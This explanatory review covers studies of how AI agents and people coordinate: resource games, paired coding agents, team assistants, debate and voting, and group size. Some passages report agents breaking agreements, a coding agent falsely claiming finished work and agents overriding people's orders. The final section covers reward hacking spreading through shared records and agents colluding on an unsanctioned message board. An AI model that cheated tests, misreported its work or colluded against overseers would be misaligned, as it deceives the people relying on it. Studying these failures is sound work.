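The shared stock consists of materials such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has a budget and three private projects, and each project turns a fixed mix of materials into points. After talking, the agents order at the same time, and if their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, the round is void and they earn nothing. A game lasts four rounds, and after each one the agents see what their partner bought but not what it earned.

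Suppose the stock holds 12 wood and 8 stone, and Ruth has a project that turns 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. With the whole stock she could run it four times and earn 200. If Dan has the same project, he could also earn 200 alone, but the most they can earn together is still 200. Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the best joint result by the sum of the two best individual results, here 200/400 = 0.5. If Dan's project needed only gold, both could earn their maximum and the ratio would be 1. The games used ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

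The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve on the first attempt when it worked alone and saw both sides' projects. So when a pair missed the joint optimum, the problem wasn't too hard for either model.

Messages helped mainly by preventing void rounds. At the highest level of conflict, pairs avoided a void round 21.8% of the time without messages and 69.5% of the time with them. If all rounds count equally, silent pairs earned about 83% of the optimum (18.0/21.8) in rounds that weren't void, compared with 91% for pairs that talked. Most of the gain from communication therefore came from agents learning roughly how much their partner would buy, which takes very few bits.

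### What full information changed

The researchers then gave each agent in one pair, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the complete list of its partner's projects before they started talking. The agents no longer had to describe their projects accurately or ask good questions to learn what their partner wanted. The table compares 120 games with private projects to 120 with revealed ones.

| | Projects private | Projects revealed |
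|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agent misread its partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Average share of the joint optimum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Void rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Rounds that reached the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Improvable plans that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

A language model judged the misreadings and abandoned agreements from the transcripts, and its judgments matched those of human readers only moderately well. The fall in misreadings is much too large to be explained by judging errors. Part of the fall is almost automatic, though, because an agent can hardly misunderstand its partner's projects when its own instructions list them.

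Better understanding improved joint action. The average score rose by 5.7 points, about two thirds of which came from having fewer void rounds. But pairs found the best plan no more often, reaching it in about 254 of 480 rounds with private projects and 240 with revealed ones. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, so revealing projects may still help pairs find the best plan slightly more often, but not in proportion to the fall in misreadings.

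Conflicts of interest can't explain all of the agents' failures to reach the joint optimum. When goals conflict, the optimum may require one agent to accept less than it could get, so agents that understand each other may still put their own interests first. But when goals were fully compatible, each agent could earn its own maximum, and pairs still reached the optimum in only 64.4% of rounds with full information, compared with 69.4% without it.

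The experiment revealed goals but left the agents to settle their plans. Ruth could know all of Dan's projects and still not know which one he would pursue in a given round, because he might not have decided. In 12 further games, the agents also saw each other's reward functions, and they reached the optimum in 64.6% of rounds, the best rate in the study. This result comes from only 48 rounds.

When conflict was strongest, a mixed pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the optimum, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair did better even though two copies of the same model might be expected to understand each other best. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when agents compete for the same materials.

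### Plans that nobody reopened

Agents were good at correcting obvious failures, and pairs almost never repeated their orders after a void round. But they often left a poor plan alone when the round had gone tolerably well. In games where the projects stayed the same, there were 339 rounds in which a pair had a workable plan it could have improved, and the pair repeated the plan exactly in 29.2% of them.

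Anchoring, the pull of an early figure or proposal, was stronger in this game when the agents remembered earlier rounds. Pairs that kept their memories repeated plans they could have improved 40.7% of the time. When the researchers erased one agent's memory after every round, the rate fell to 15.9%, because the pair had to negotiate again.

Memory still helped in other ways. When a partner's memory disappeared, GPT-5 mini reached the optimum less often by 6.3 percentage points and Qwen 3.5 Flash by 7.7. Remembering what worked is useful as long as something also prompts the agents to check whether another plan would work better.

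Full information seems to have removed one such prompt. When Ruth doesn't know Dan's projects, she has to ask about them, and his answer may reveal a better plan. If she can already see them, she may treat the first reasonable plan as final. Yao and colleagues found that with full information, pairs settled early and didn't renegotiate. The doubling of repeated plans in the table probably rests on only a few dozen cases per condition, since the whole study had 339 cases across six pairings.

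Some plans were poor because an agent proposed them before it knew anything. Agents that told their partner exactly what to take usually did so in their first message. In the first round, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and about 40% of those they followed fell short of the best result. Other pairs divided a material equally. This is easy to agree on, but if Ruth needs mostly wood and Dan needs mostly stone, splitting both equally leaves them with materials they can't use. About half of the equal splits fell short of the best result.

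A pair could also share an unequal result fairly by taking turns, with Ruth getting the larger reward in one round and Dan in the next. Only 2.2% of pairs in games with unchanging projects took turns through all four rounds.

### Agreements that agents didn't keep

Some pairs agreed on a good plan and then ordered something else. The judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of void rounds, compared with 17.1% of all rounds. For example, Ruth might understand that Dan intends to take six units of stone and reduce her own order to fit, but Dan then orders eight.

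Yao and colleagues describe two ways this happened. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split reworked its order from scratch, without mentioning the proposal in its private notes. In others, after its partner accepted the split, the agent noticed an order that would earn it more and placed that instead.

The first kind looks more like forgetting. The second may be ordinary cheating, since promises in this game aren't binding and breaking one can benefit the player who breaks it. The researchers say they still need to distinguish rational defection from failures of communication. In either case, telling Ruth more about Dan's projects won't protect her, and the rate of abandoned agreements hardly changed when the researchers revealed the projects.

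### Where to edit and what to build

Coding agents face a similar problem when they build on each other's work. Khatua and colleagues created 652 tasks much like Ruth and Dan's job, based on real open-source programs. Each agent can read only its own instructions, but the two can message each other at any time. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so they know the features can work together.

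Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

A merge conflict usually means that both agents changed the same lines. Ruth and Dan can avoid one by agreeing that she will edit lines 40 to 60 and he will edit lines 61 to 80. But if her function returns the location of the backup and his code expects the backup itself, their edits will merge cleanly and the program will fail. Khatua and colleagues call agreement about where to edit spatial and agreement about what the code should do semantic. In one of their cases, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values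 their code should use.

That case failed at step 1 because the messages left out something the agents needed. To find out how common such failures were, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

- In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information or answer the questions that their decisions depended on.

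By this count, about three quarters of the failures happened after an agent had stated its plan or made a promise. Fifty cases is a small sample, and deciding on the main cause of each failure takes judgment. An agent that ignores its partner's plan may have misunderstood it (step 2) or understood it but failed to adjust (step 3), and the first category covers both.

In one example of a broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't verify it because the agents were working on separate copies of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, but a coding partner on a separate copy has to accept some of them.

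The timing and content of messages mattered more than their number. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29.4% of attempts ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference appeared at seven of eight difficulty levels, so easier tasks probably don't explain it. Attempts without conflicts also contained more line numbers and file names, and fewer questions per plan. The researchers think agents asked questions because they were already in trouble. These findings are correlations, and they concern merge conflicts rather than whether the agents completed the task.

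Keeping track of more partners is harder still. In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Later coding agents

The models in those tests date from 2025. Newer models succeed more often, but splitting the work between agents can still lower their success rate. *Relic* (2026) compares three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks of the same kind. A single agent succeeded on 26 tasks and an ordinary pair on 13. A pair using Relic, a system for organizing agents, made each agent responsible for one feature and put neither in charge, and it succeeded on 28.

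The ordinary pair therefore did half as well as one agent, even with a stronger model. Better organization removed the loss without a better model, although the difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one. On 469 tasks from the full benchmark, pairs using Relic succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier result from a pair of equals. The smaller comparison is better evidence about organization because it holds the model fixed.

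### Restricting an existing channel

Chen and colleagues tested bandwidth more directly by limiting the length or frequency of messages between agents that could already talk. They conclude that narrower channels reduce cooperation. Their main evidence comes from an investment game in which three agents choose between investing for themselves and investing in a shared pot that earns the group more. In the restricted version, each agent had to wait at least five actions between messages.

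The researchers tested basic agents and agents with extra guidance drawn from theories of collaboration. The table shows the percentage of investments that went to the shared pot.

| Model | Basic, normal | Basic, restricted | Guided, normal | Guided, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 61.2 | 0 | 82.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0 | 0 | 56.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 83.1 | 6.7 |

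Chen and colleagues say that cooperation dropped for all four models, but the table doesn't support this. Of the eight rates, two were zero before the restriction and couldn't fall, one rose by 26 points, two fell by less than four points, and three fell by a large amount.

Each figure may also come from very few games. In another task, three agents share facts about several candidates and then vote, and every accuracy figure is 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100%, the only values that a single game with three voters can produce. If the investment game also had only one or a few runs per condition, one unusual conversation could explain a large drop.

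Results in the other tasks were mixed. In a trading game, limiting agents to one message a minute lowered their average wealth in two of eight comparisons, raised it in three and left it unchanged in three. In the map task, where a guide describes a route for a follower to draw, a six-word limit lowered accuracy in three comparisons and raised it in five. The researchers also count less progress per message as a sign of worse coordination, but shorter messages would tend to reduce it even if the pair coordinated just as well.

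Letting the guide see the drawing had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5. Guided agents improved from 0.49 to 0.97, nearly the same as the basic agents in the first section (0.52 to 0.98). (According to one passage in the paper, the guide has this view in the baseline too, but the appendix and the results treat it as a separate condition.) With the view, the guide could tell when the route had gone wrong in time to fix it. Erasing and undoing made up 36% of the basic follower's drawing actions, up from none when the guide couldn't see the drawing.

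One exchange in the investment game shows that agents can understand each other accurately and cooperate less as a result. An agent noted that the others had "explicitly confirmed they are also prioritizing individual investments". Knowing this gave each agent a reason not to contribute, and the group kept its money out of the shared pot.

### When a message arrives after the decision

Newer models can also fail because they act before reading what their partners sent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared single agents serving several people with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The work was part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

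In one setting, assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared food order or travel booking. One person made a specific request, such as asking for only a side dish or offering to pay extra so the trip would be cheaper for the others. When one assistant served everybody, the final order honored the request 88% of the time with Claude Opus 5 and 75% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams of separate assistants that could message each other did so 44% and 37% of the time, respectively.

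The requests were short, and the assistants almost always passed them on. Across four models, in 94 to 99% of completed team orders, an assistant had sent a message about the request to the agent placing the order before it ordered. But the message had entered that agent's context, the text it works from, before it ordered in only 47 to 67% of completed orders. Teams honored 56 to 68% of the requests that had entered the context in time and 19 to 36% of those that hadn't.

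The message had already been sent, so a wider channel wouldn't have fixed this. The agent needed to read it before placing the order. So Paliskara and colleagues added a rule to the ordering system that blocked an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages. They tested the rule by repeating team orders that had failed.

| Change to the failed order | Opus 5, request honored | Sonnet 5, request honored |
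|---|---|---|
| None, simply repeated | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only one chosen agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes and approval of each person's items | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row matters because many failures disappeared when the same team tried again. The rule about unread messages added about 28 points to the improvement from retrying for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge added almost nothing, perhaps because that agent could still order before reading its messages.

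Even when requests arrived before the order, teams ignored about a third or more of them. In 65 to 77% of team attempts, depending on the model, at least one agent changed someone else's item against that person's wishes.

Telling the agents how to behave helped only partly, since an agent can know a rule and its partner's wishes and still act against both. The researchers added written rules against ordering before everyone had chosen something and against changing another person's items without asking. The share of honored requests rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the single assistant. Opus 5 teams made unwanted changes in 73% of attempts, about as often as without the rules.

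### Information that nobody acts on

Another setting in the same study separates having information from using it. Agents for 17 to 52 callers try to arrange urgent appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full. They must move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient in time and find a new slot for the person they moved. In the harder version, the facts that make a case urgent arrive over several calls.

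Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of these harder cases, while a single agent handling every call succeeded in 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. For 57% of these patients, the agent handling the patient had all the facts when it took its last action. That agent often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

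The agents received new instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Across the easier and harder versions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Those scores are higher than a single agent's, but the single agent didn't have the new instructions. Opus 5 teams did about equally well with every set of instructions that included the same-day rule, so they seem mostly to have lacked a clear idea of what to do with the facts.

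In the clinic, being able to send messages didn't reliably help. Teams whose agents couldn't message each other could still read shared patient notes, and for four of the five models they did at least as well as teams with messaging. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. When agents had to share a budget for computing work and had no shared notes, messages raised Opus 5 teams from 7% of the best possible result to 30%, still below the 64% that a single agent reached.

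These agents served different people, so some of the lost performance may come from conflicting loyalties rather than poor coordination. A test with a shared queue for software changes suggests that agents also do worse when they don't know the priorities. Four agents decided which changes to finish before a release, and Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value. The score rose to 97% when the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority, had a team leader announce at the start which change to drop, and told everyone to follow the leader. Once Opus 5 agents knew the order, they did about as well without the leader, though these tests had only five runs per scenario.

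### Making plans dependable

A simple calculation shows why these other problems limit what understanding can achieve. Suppose Ruth understands Dan's plan 80% of the time, he keeps to it 70% of the time, and news of any problem reaches her in time 60% of the time. If they need all three and the three are independent, they succeed

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34%

of the time. Perfect understanding would raise that only to 42%. If news always arrived in time, they would succeed 56% of the time with no better understanding than before.

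Commitments are more useful when a partner can check them. In the coding attempts that succeeded, Khatua and colleagues sometimes saw agents assign exact ranges of lines, confirm who would do what, or choose between two fully described plans. The researchers suggest that agents also paste in a function's signature, which gives its name, its inputs and often the type of result it returns. If Dan sends Ruth that one line, she can write code to fit it and test whether the finished function matches, which she couldn't do from a page about his progress.

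Designers can also make some promises hard to break. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner assigns each a separate part of the code and orders the merges so that each change goes in before the code that depends on it. This works only if the planner divides the code accurately and the agents stay within their parts. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes to enforce those boundaries. Agents declare what they intend to change, and the system checks whether two declarations are compatible. Its designers had planned a test on 30 pairs of features but had not yet run it.

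A commitment that nobody can change would make anchoring worse. If Dan discovers halfway through that compressing after the backup doesn't work, he should be able to change his plan without silently breaking his promise. He and Ruth could agree that a change counts only once the other has acknowledged it, and merge their unfinished code at a set time to see whether the plan still works. Ruth would then learn about the problem while she still had time to rewrite her half.

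## When more communication makes a group decide worse

Acknowledgments and regular merges would help Ruth and Dan keep their plans consistent, but they take time. In a larger group, extra communication can do more harm than using up time, even when everyone wants the same result, because people may copy each other's mistakes or give too much weight to whoever knows least.

### Time spent on messages

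A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who could communicate, and that number grows much faster than the group. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks used this to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

Suppose each programmer spends 5% of the week keeping up with each colleague. In one week, a team of n then produces

n × [1 − 0.05(n − 1)]

weeks' worth of code. Two programmers produce 1.9 weeks' worth, five produce 4, and ten produce 5.5. An eleventh adds nothing, and after that each new member costs the others more time than they contribute. A team of 20 produces only one week's worth.

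Suppose the team gets a tool for longer messages, and everyone spends 10% of the week on each colleague instead of 5%. The team of ten now writes one week's worth of code instead of 5.5. The longer messages would have to prevent a lot of wasted work to make up for that. Messages often don't prevent that much, because some repeat earlier ones, as in *CooperBench*, and a reader can fail to use even a complete message.

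Nine of the ten programmers could instead talk only to the tenth, who acts as coordinator. This takes nine links instead of 45. If each link again takes up 5% of both people's week, the team produces 9.1 weeks' worth of code. But the other nine then learn only what the coordinator notices and passes on.

Studies of human teams suggest that what people tell each other matters more than how often they talk. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, combined 150 studies of 9,702 teams. Performance had a correlation of 0.36 with the quality of communication and 0.19 with its frequency. The correlation was strongest (0.52) for measures of whether members discussed information thoroughly and used it, and weakest (0.15) for measures of volume, such as message counts.

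The link with frequency is still positive, so these correlations don't show that talking more makes teams worse. Marlow and colleagues suggest that too much communication may add noise. They couldn't test whether communication starts to hurt beyond some point, because the studies measured frequency in incompatible ways. Their estimates allow for a negative link in some kinds of team.

The gap between quality and frequency may also be partly misleading. Teams in trouble may talk more, which would make frequency look less useful than it is. Successful teams may rate their communication as good in hindsight, which would exaggerate the benefit of quality. The average team had only about five members, so these studies provide little evidence about groups where the number of links becomes a serious problem.

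A small test with AI agents found little benefit from extra members. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of three and five language models discussed logic puzzles. The groups of five had ten pairs of models, compared with three pairs in the smaller groups, but their final scores averaged 0.798 against 0.789, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why copied errors don't cancel out

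Suppose 25 programmers each estimate how many hours a job will take. Each is typically off by 10 hours, and is as likely to guess too high as too low. If they make their estimates separately, many of the errors cancel out, and the average is typically off by only

10/√25 = 2 hours.

If the first programmer announces an estimate and the other 24 repeat it, the average is off by 10 hours. The group also looks more reliable than it is, because everyone agrees.

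Most groups fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

10 × √(r + (1 − r)/25).

With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 7.2 hours. Asking a thousand people instead of 25 would reduce it only to about 7.1.

The same thing happens with votes. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is right 70% of the time.

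In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how copying can mislead a group even when it is sensible for each person. Suppose people take turns choosing between two designs. Each has a private test that picks the better design 70% of the time, and can see which designs earlier people chose but not their test results. If the first two people choose the same design, the third should choose it too, even if her own test picks the other one, because the two earlier results outweigh hers. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no test after the first two affects what the group chooses.

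The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the next two people start afresh. The group therefore ends up copying the wrong design

0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 16%

of the time, however many people join. A hundred people who voted without seeing each other's choices would almost never pick the wrong one.

A wider channel could prevent this mistake, which happens because people learn each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. If people announced their test results as well as their choices, the third person and everyone after her would each add a new result to the total.

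### How much contact a group should have

Copying also reduces the number of ideas a group tries. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents working on a problem with many fairly good solutions and a few excellent ones. Each agent copied a neighbor who had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. In dense networks, good solutions spread quickly, but soon every agent had the same one and the group stopped improving. Sparse networks improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions.

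People don't always behave like those agents. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for the most valuable spots. Groups did better when news could reach everyone in a few steps, even on a landscape that should have favored slower networks.

The best network may depend on what the group needs at the time. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) also studied groups of 16. When people's contacts were also in contact with each other, the group found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Ruth and her colleagues might therefore do well to share test results freely but work out the cause of a bug separately.

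Groups could also alternate between working alone and comparing results. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups could always see each other's solutions, some could see them only in certain rounds, and some never could. Groups with constant contact had good average solutions but explored less. Groups without contact found the best route more often, but their average was lower. Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as groups without contact, and their average was about as good as with constant contact.

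Solutions improved most when people saw each other's work after a period apart, because by then they had different solutions to learn from. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their own best solutions raised the average and reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. Similarly, in the resource-sharing game in the previous section, pairs that remembered earlier rounds were more likely to repeat plans they could have improved.

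### Debate and voting among language models

Developers often have several copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) examined how much of this method's benefit comes from the discussion. They gave five agents seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The agents either debated, revising their answers over two to five rounds, or voted on their first answers without any discussion. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for two models.

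| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting immediately did better than the best form of debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The gap between voting and debate was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen agents that voted immediately got 99% right. When they all read each other's answers before voting, they got 76% right after two rounds and 67% after three.

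Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose Dan has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so he gives the right answer 60% of the time. He then reads five answers, including his own, and adds one count for each. If the other agents hold the same belief, an average of three of the five answers will be right. His expected chance of being right in the next round is therefore

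(3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 60%.

In any one debate, his belief in the right answer may rise to 80% if he sees five right answers, or fall to 30% if he sees none. On average the gains and losses balance, so his expected belief never changes. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

Debate can still make the group's vote worse. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate made all five always agree but left each agent's accuracy at 60%, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

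The proof depends on how the agents treat each other's answers.

- They count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a good argument persuades them no more than a bad one.
- The average belief of the agents that Dan hears from matches his own. If they knew more than he did, his belief would tend to improve. (An extension covers agents with different beliefs by tracking the whole group's belief, which still stays the same on average.)

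The first assumption is the easiest to dispute, since people debate partly because a good argument can change someone's mind. The results are partly consistent with this objection, because several forms of debate beat voting in medicine and common sense, though only by about one to three percentage points. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate scored 84.2% in medicine and voting scored 82.4%. But the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

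The researchers also tried to make right answers more persuasive. When they locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy rose well above that of voting, but this requires already knowing the answers. A more realistic rule let agents keep any answer that matched the majority in the previous round. In two-round debates between Qwen agents, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, almost as high as voting immediately.

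The proof doesn't apply to agents who know different things. In the earlier example of the two connectors, for instance, a vote would have been useless. The agents in these debates all had the same question and the same training, so they had little new information to give each other. The models were also small, though a larger 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results on the two question sets tested.

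### Replacing luck with bias

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) is one of the few studies of AI groups that varied bandwidth directly. Groups of language models repeatedly named the same object, using a small set of made-up labels. No label was correct, and the agents got no reward for agreeing, but they usually ended up agreeing.

In Tanaka's model, each agent assigns a probability to every label. A speaker picks labels at random according to its probabilities, and a listener shifts its own probabilities toward the labels it hears. If the speaker can send only one label, the listener treats that random choice as evidence and becomes more likely to use the same label. An early random choice can therefore spread until everyone uses the same label.

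A speaker that can send m labels conveys its beliefs more accurately, and the random push toward agreement shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o matched this prediction. If speakers could send all their probabilities exactly, agents who began with no preference would never develop one.

Agents often do have a slight preference, and a wider channel then gives it more influence. Suppose each speaker's bias multiplies the odds of one of two labels by e^h. With N agents who move a fraction α of the way toward each message, the chance that the favored label wins is roughly

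1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

Suppose 50 agents move halfway toward each message, with a bias of h = 0.01 that raises the odds of one label by about 1%. That label wins about 73% of the time if the agents send one label at a time, and about 98% of the time if they send four. Increasing the size of the group also makes the favored label more likely to win. When GPT-4o agents chose between "dog" and "cat", either could win in a group of eight, but "cat" consistently won in a group of 800.

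So a wider channel makes the result less random, but this helps only if the shared bias favors a good answer. Copies of the same model may well share a bias toward a bad answer. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because no label was better than another.

### Listening too much to the weaker partner

Two people can also make a worse decision together than one of them would make alone. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues had pairs of people decide which of two images contained a faint target. Each person first answered alone. If their answers differed, they discussed them and chose one. Pairs with similar ability at the task did better than their better member, even without being told whether their earlier answers were right. Pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member.

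The results fit a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. Suppose Ruth's visual evidence on each trial is a number, positive if the target seems to be in the first image and negative if it seems to be in the second. The number's average size is c, the strength of the target, and its random error has a standard deviation of σ. Her sensitivity is s = 1/σ, so it is higher when her evidence is less noisy.

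1. Ruth's confidence is her evidence divided by her own typical error. It averages c × s₁ and always has a standard deviation of 1. Dan's confidence works the same way and averages c × s₂.
2. They add their confidences and choose the image that the total favors. The total averages c(s₁ + s₂). Because their errors are independent, it has a standard deviation of √2.
3. Dividing the average by c√2 gives the sensitivity of the pair, (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

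If Ruth is the better observer, the pair beats her only when

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, or s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

Dan therefore has to be at least about 41% as sensitive as Ruth. Below that, she would do better to ignore him.

The pair could always do at least as well as Ruth if they multiplied each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding the results. Their combined sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²). The table sets Ruth's sensitivity to 1.

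| Dan's sensitivity | Pair that adds confidences | Pair that also weighs sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

One number describing Dan's reliability would supply the missing information for the whole session, but he may not know it. In some trials, the researchers secretly gave one partner a noisier image, and the pair then did worse than its better member alone. A longer discussion wouldn't help much if Dan couldn't tell that his image was worse.

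Sharing confidence doesn't take much bandwidth either. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019), partners moved linked handles left or right to choose between two answers. While deciding, they could communicate only by feeling each other push. Pairs with similar sensitivity did better than either member alone, much as pairs who talked had, and decided five times as fast as those pairs.

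Asher Koriat (2012) got the same kind of benefit without communication by pairing people's separate answers and using the more confident one. This worked on questions that most people got right. On questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair, because people's confidence reflected how widely others shared their answer, not whether it was correct. A pair who discuss such a question may be misled even if they report their confidence honestly.

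### Larger groups in the Flag Game

The effects of copying and weighting also depend on group size. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) tested this with groups of 4 to 128 language models. Each group had to identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries, and each agent saw one small piece of the flag. Agents communicated in random pairs, in which one sent the other its guess of the country and a one-sentence reason. Each agent's memory held the last eight messages it had received.

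With GPT-4o agents, the average share who named the right country was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups. At every group size, agents still did better after talking than with their first guesses.

Small and large groups made different mistakes. In groups of four, all or nearly all members agreed on the wrong country in 26 to 34% of runs, depending on how much agreement the researchers required. This never happened in groups of 128. But 57 to 60% of the largest groups split between two or more countries, compared with 13 to 24% of the smallest. In one example, a group of 16 correctly agreed on France, while a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

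Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that the split depends on what evidence the group has. Some pieces point clearly to the right country, some to a plausible but wrong one, and others could belong to many flags. Agents with clear evidence tend to keep their view, while the rest copy what they hear.

Suppose 30% of pieces point to the right country and 5% to the rival. In a group of four, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that no agent has clear evidence for the right country, so the group may agree on a wrong one by accident. A group of 16 almost always has an agent with clear evidence for the right country, and has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of having at least one with clear evidence for the rival. In a group of 64, that chance rises to 96%, and an agent who supports the rival can keep winning others over.

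This explains the splits better than the fall in accuracy. If agents copied both countries equally readily, the average share with the right answer would keep rising with group size in this model. The researchers reproduced the peak only when they used the mix of evidence they had measured in each run. The share of runs ending in correct agreement fell from about half with 16 agents to about 40% with 128, but with about 40 runs at each size, chance could explain a difference that small. The decline in wrong agreement and the increase in splits are much clearer.

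The group-size test kept message length the same, so it doesn't show what a wider channel would do. An agent in a group of 128 could also remember only eight messages, which cover a much smaller fraction of the group's evidence than they would in a group of 16.

Agents also differed in how much weight they gave to others' messages. When an agent's own piece could belong to only one country, GPT-4o kept guessing that country even if every message it remembered named another. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched away from it. In groups of eight where all agents could see each other's current guesses, stronger instructions to take other agents seriously raised the share with the right answer from 54% to 81%. In pairs, accuracy was highest when the instructions gave the partner's messages somewhat more weight than the agent's own evidence, and it fell when the partner's messages got more weight than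 that.

The group's accuracy also depended on which agent had good evidence and when that agent could pass it on. In one group of eight, giving a clear piece of the German flag to the agent whose information could reach the others soonest raised the final share of right answers from 25% to 100%. Giving the same piece to some of the other agents raised it by only 13 percentage points.

### When cheating spreads

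Communication can also help agents cooperate against the wishes of the people responsible for them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had used an unsanctioned message board to do this.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from teammates. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code designed to pass the faulty test. A shared record let them see what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

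When their record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. A single example was often enough, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

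The record may have shown agents both that cheating was acceptable and how to do it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected solutions still showed how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents who then read the record cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and one agent in each network always cheated. Without labels or warnings, 11% of the others cheated in the first round after seeing a cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after the same number of rounds.

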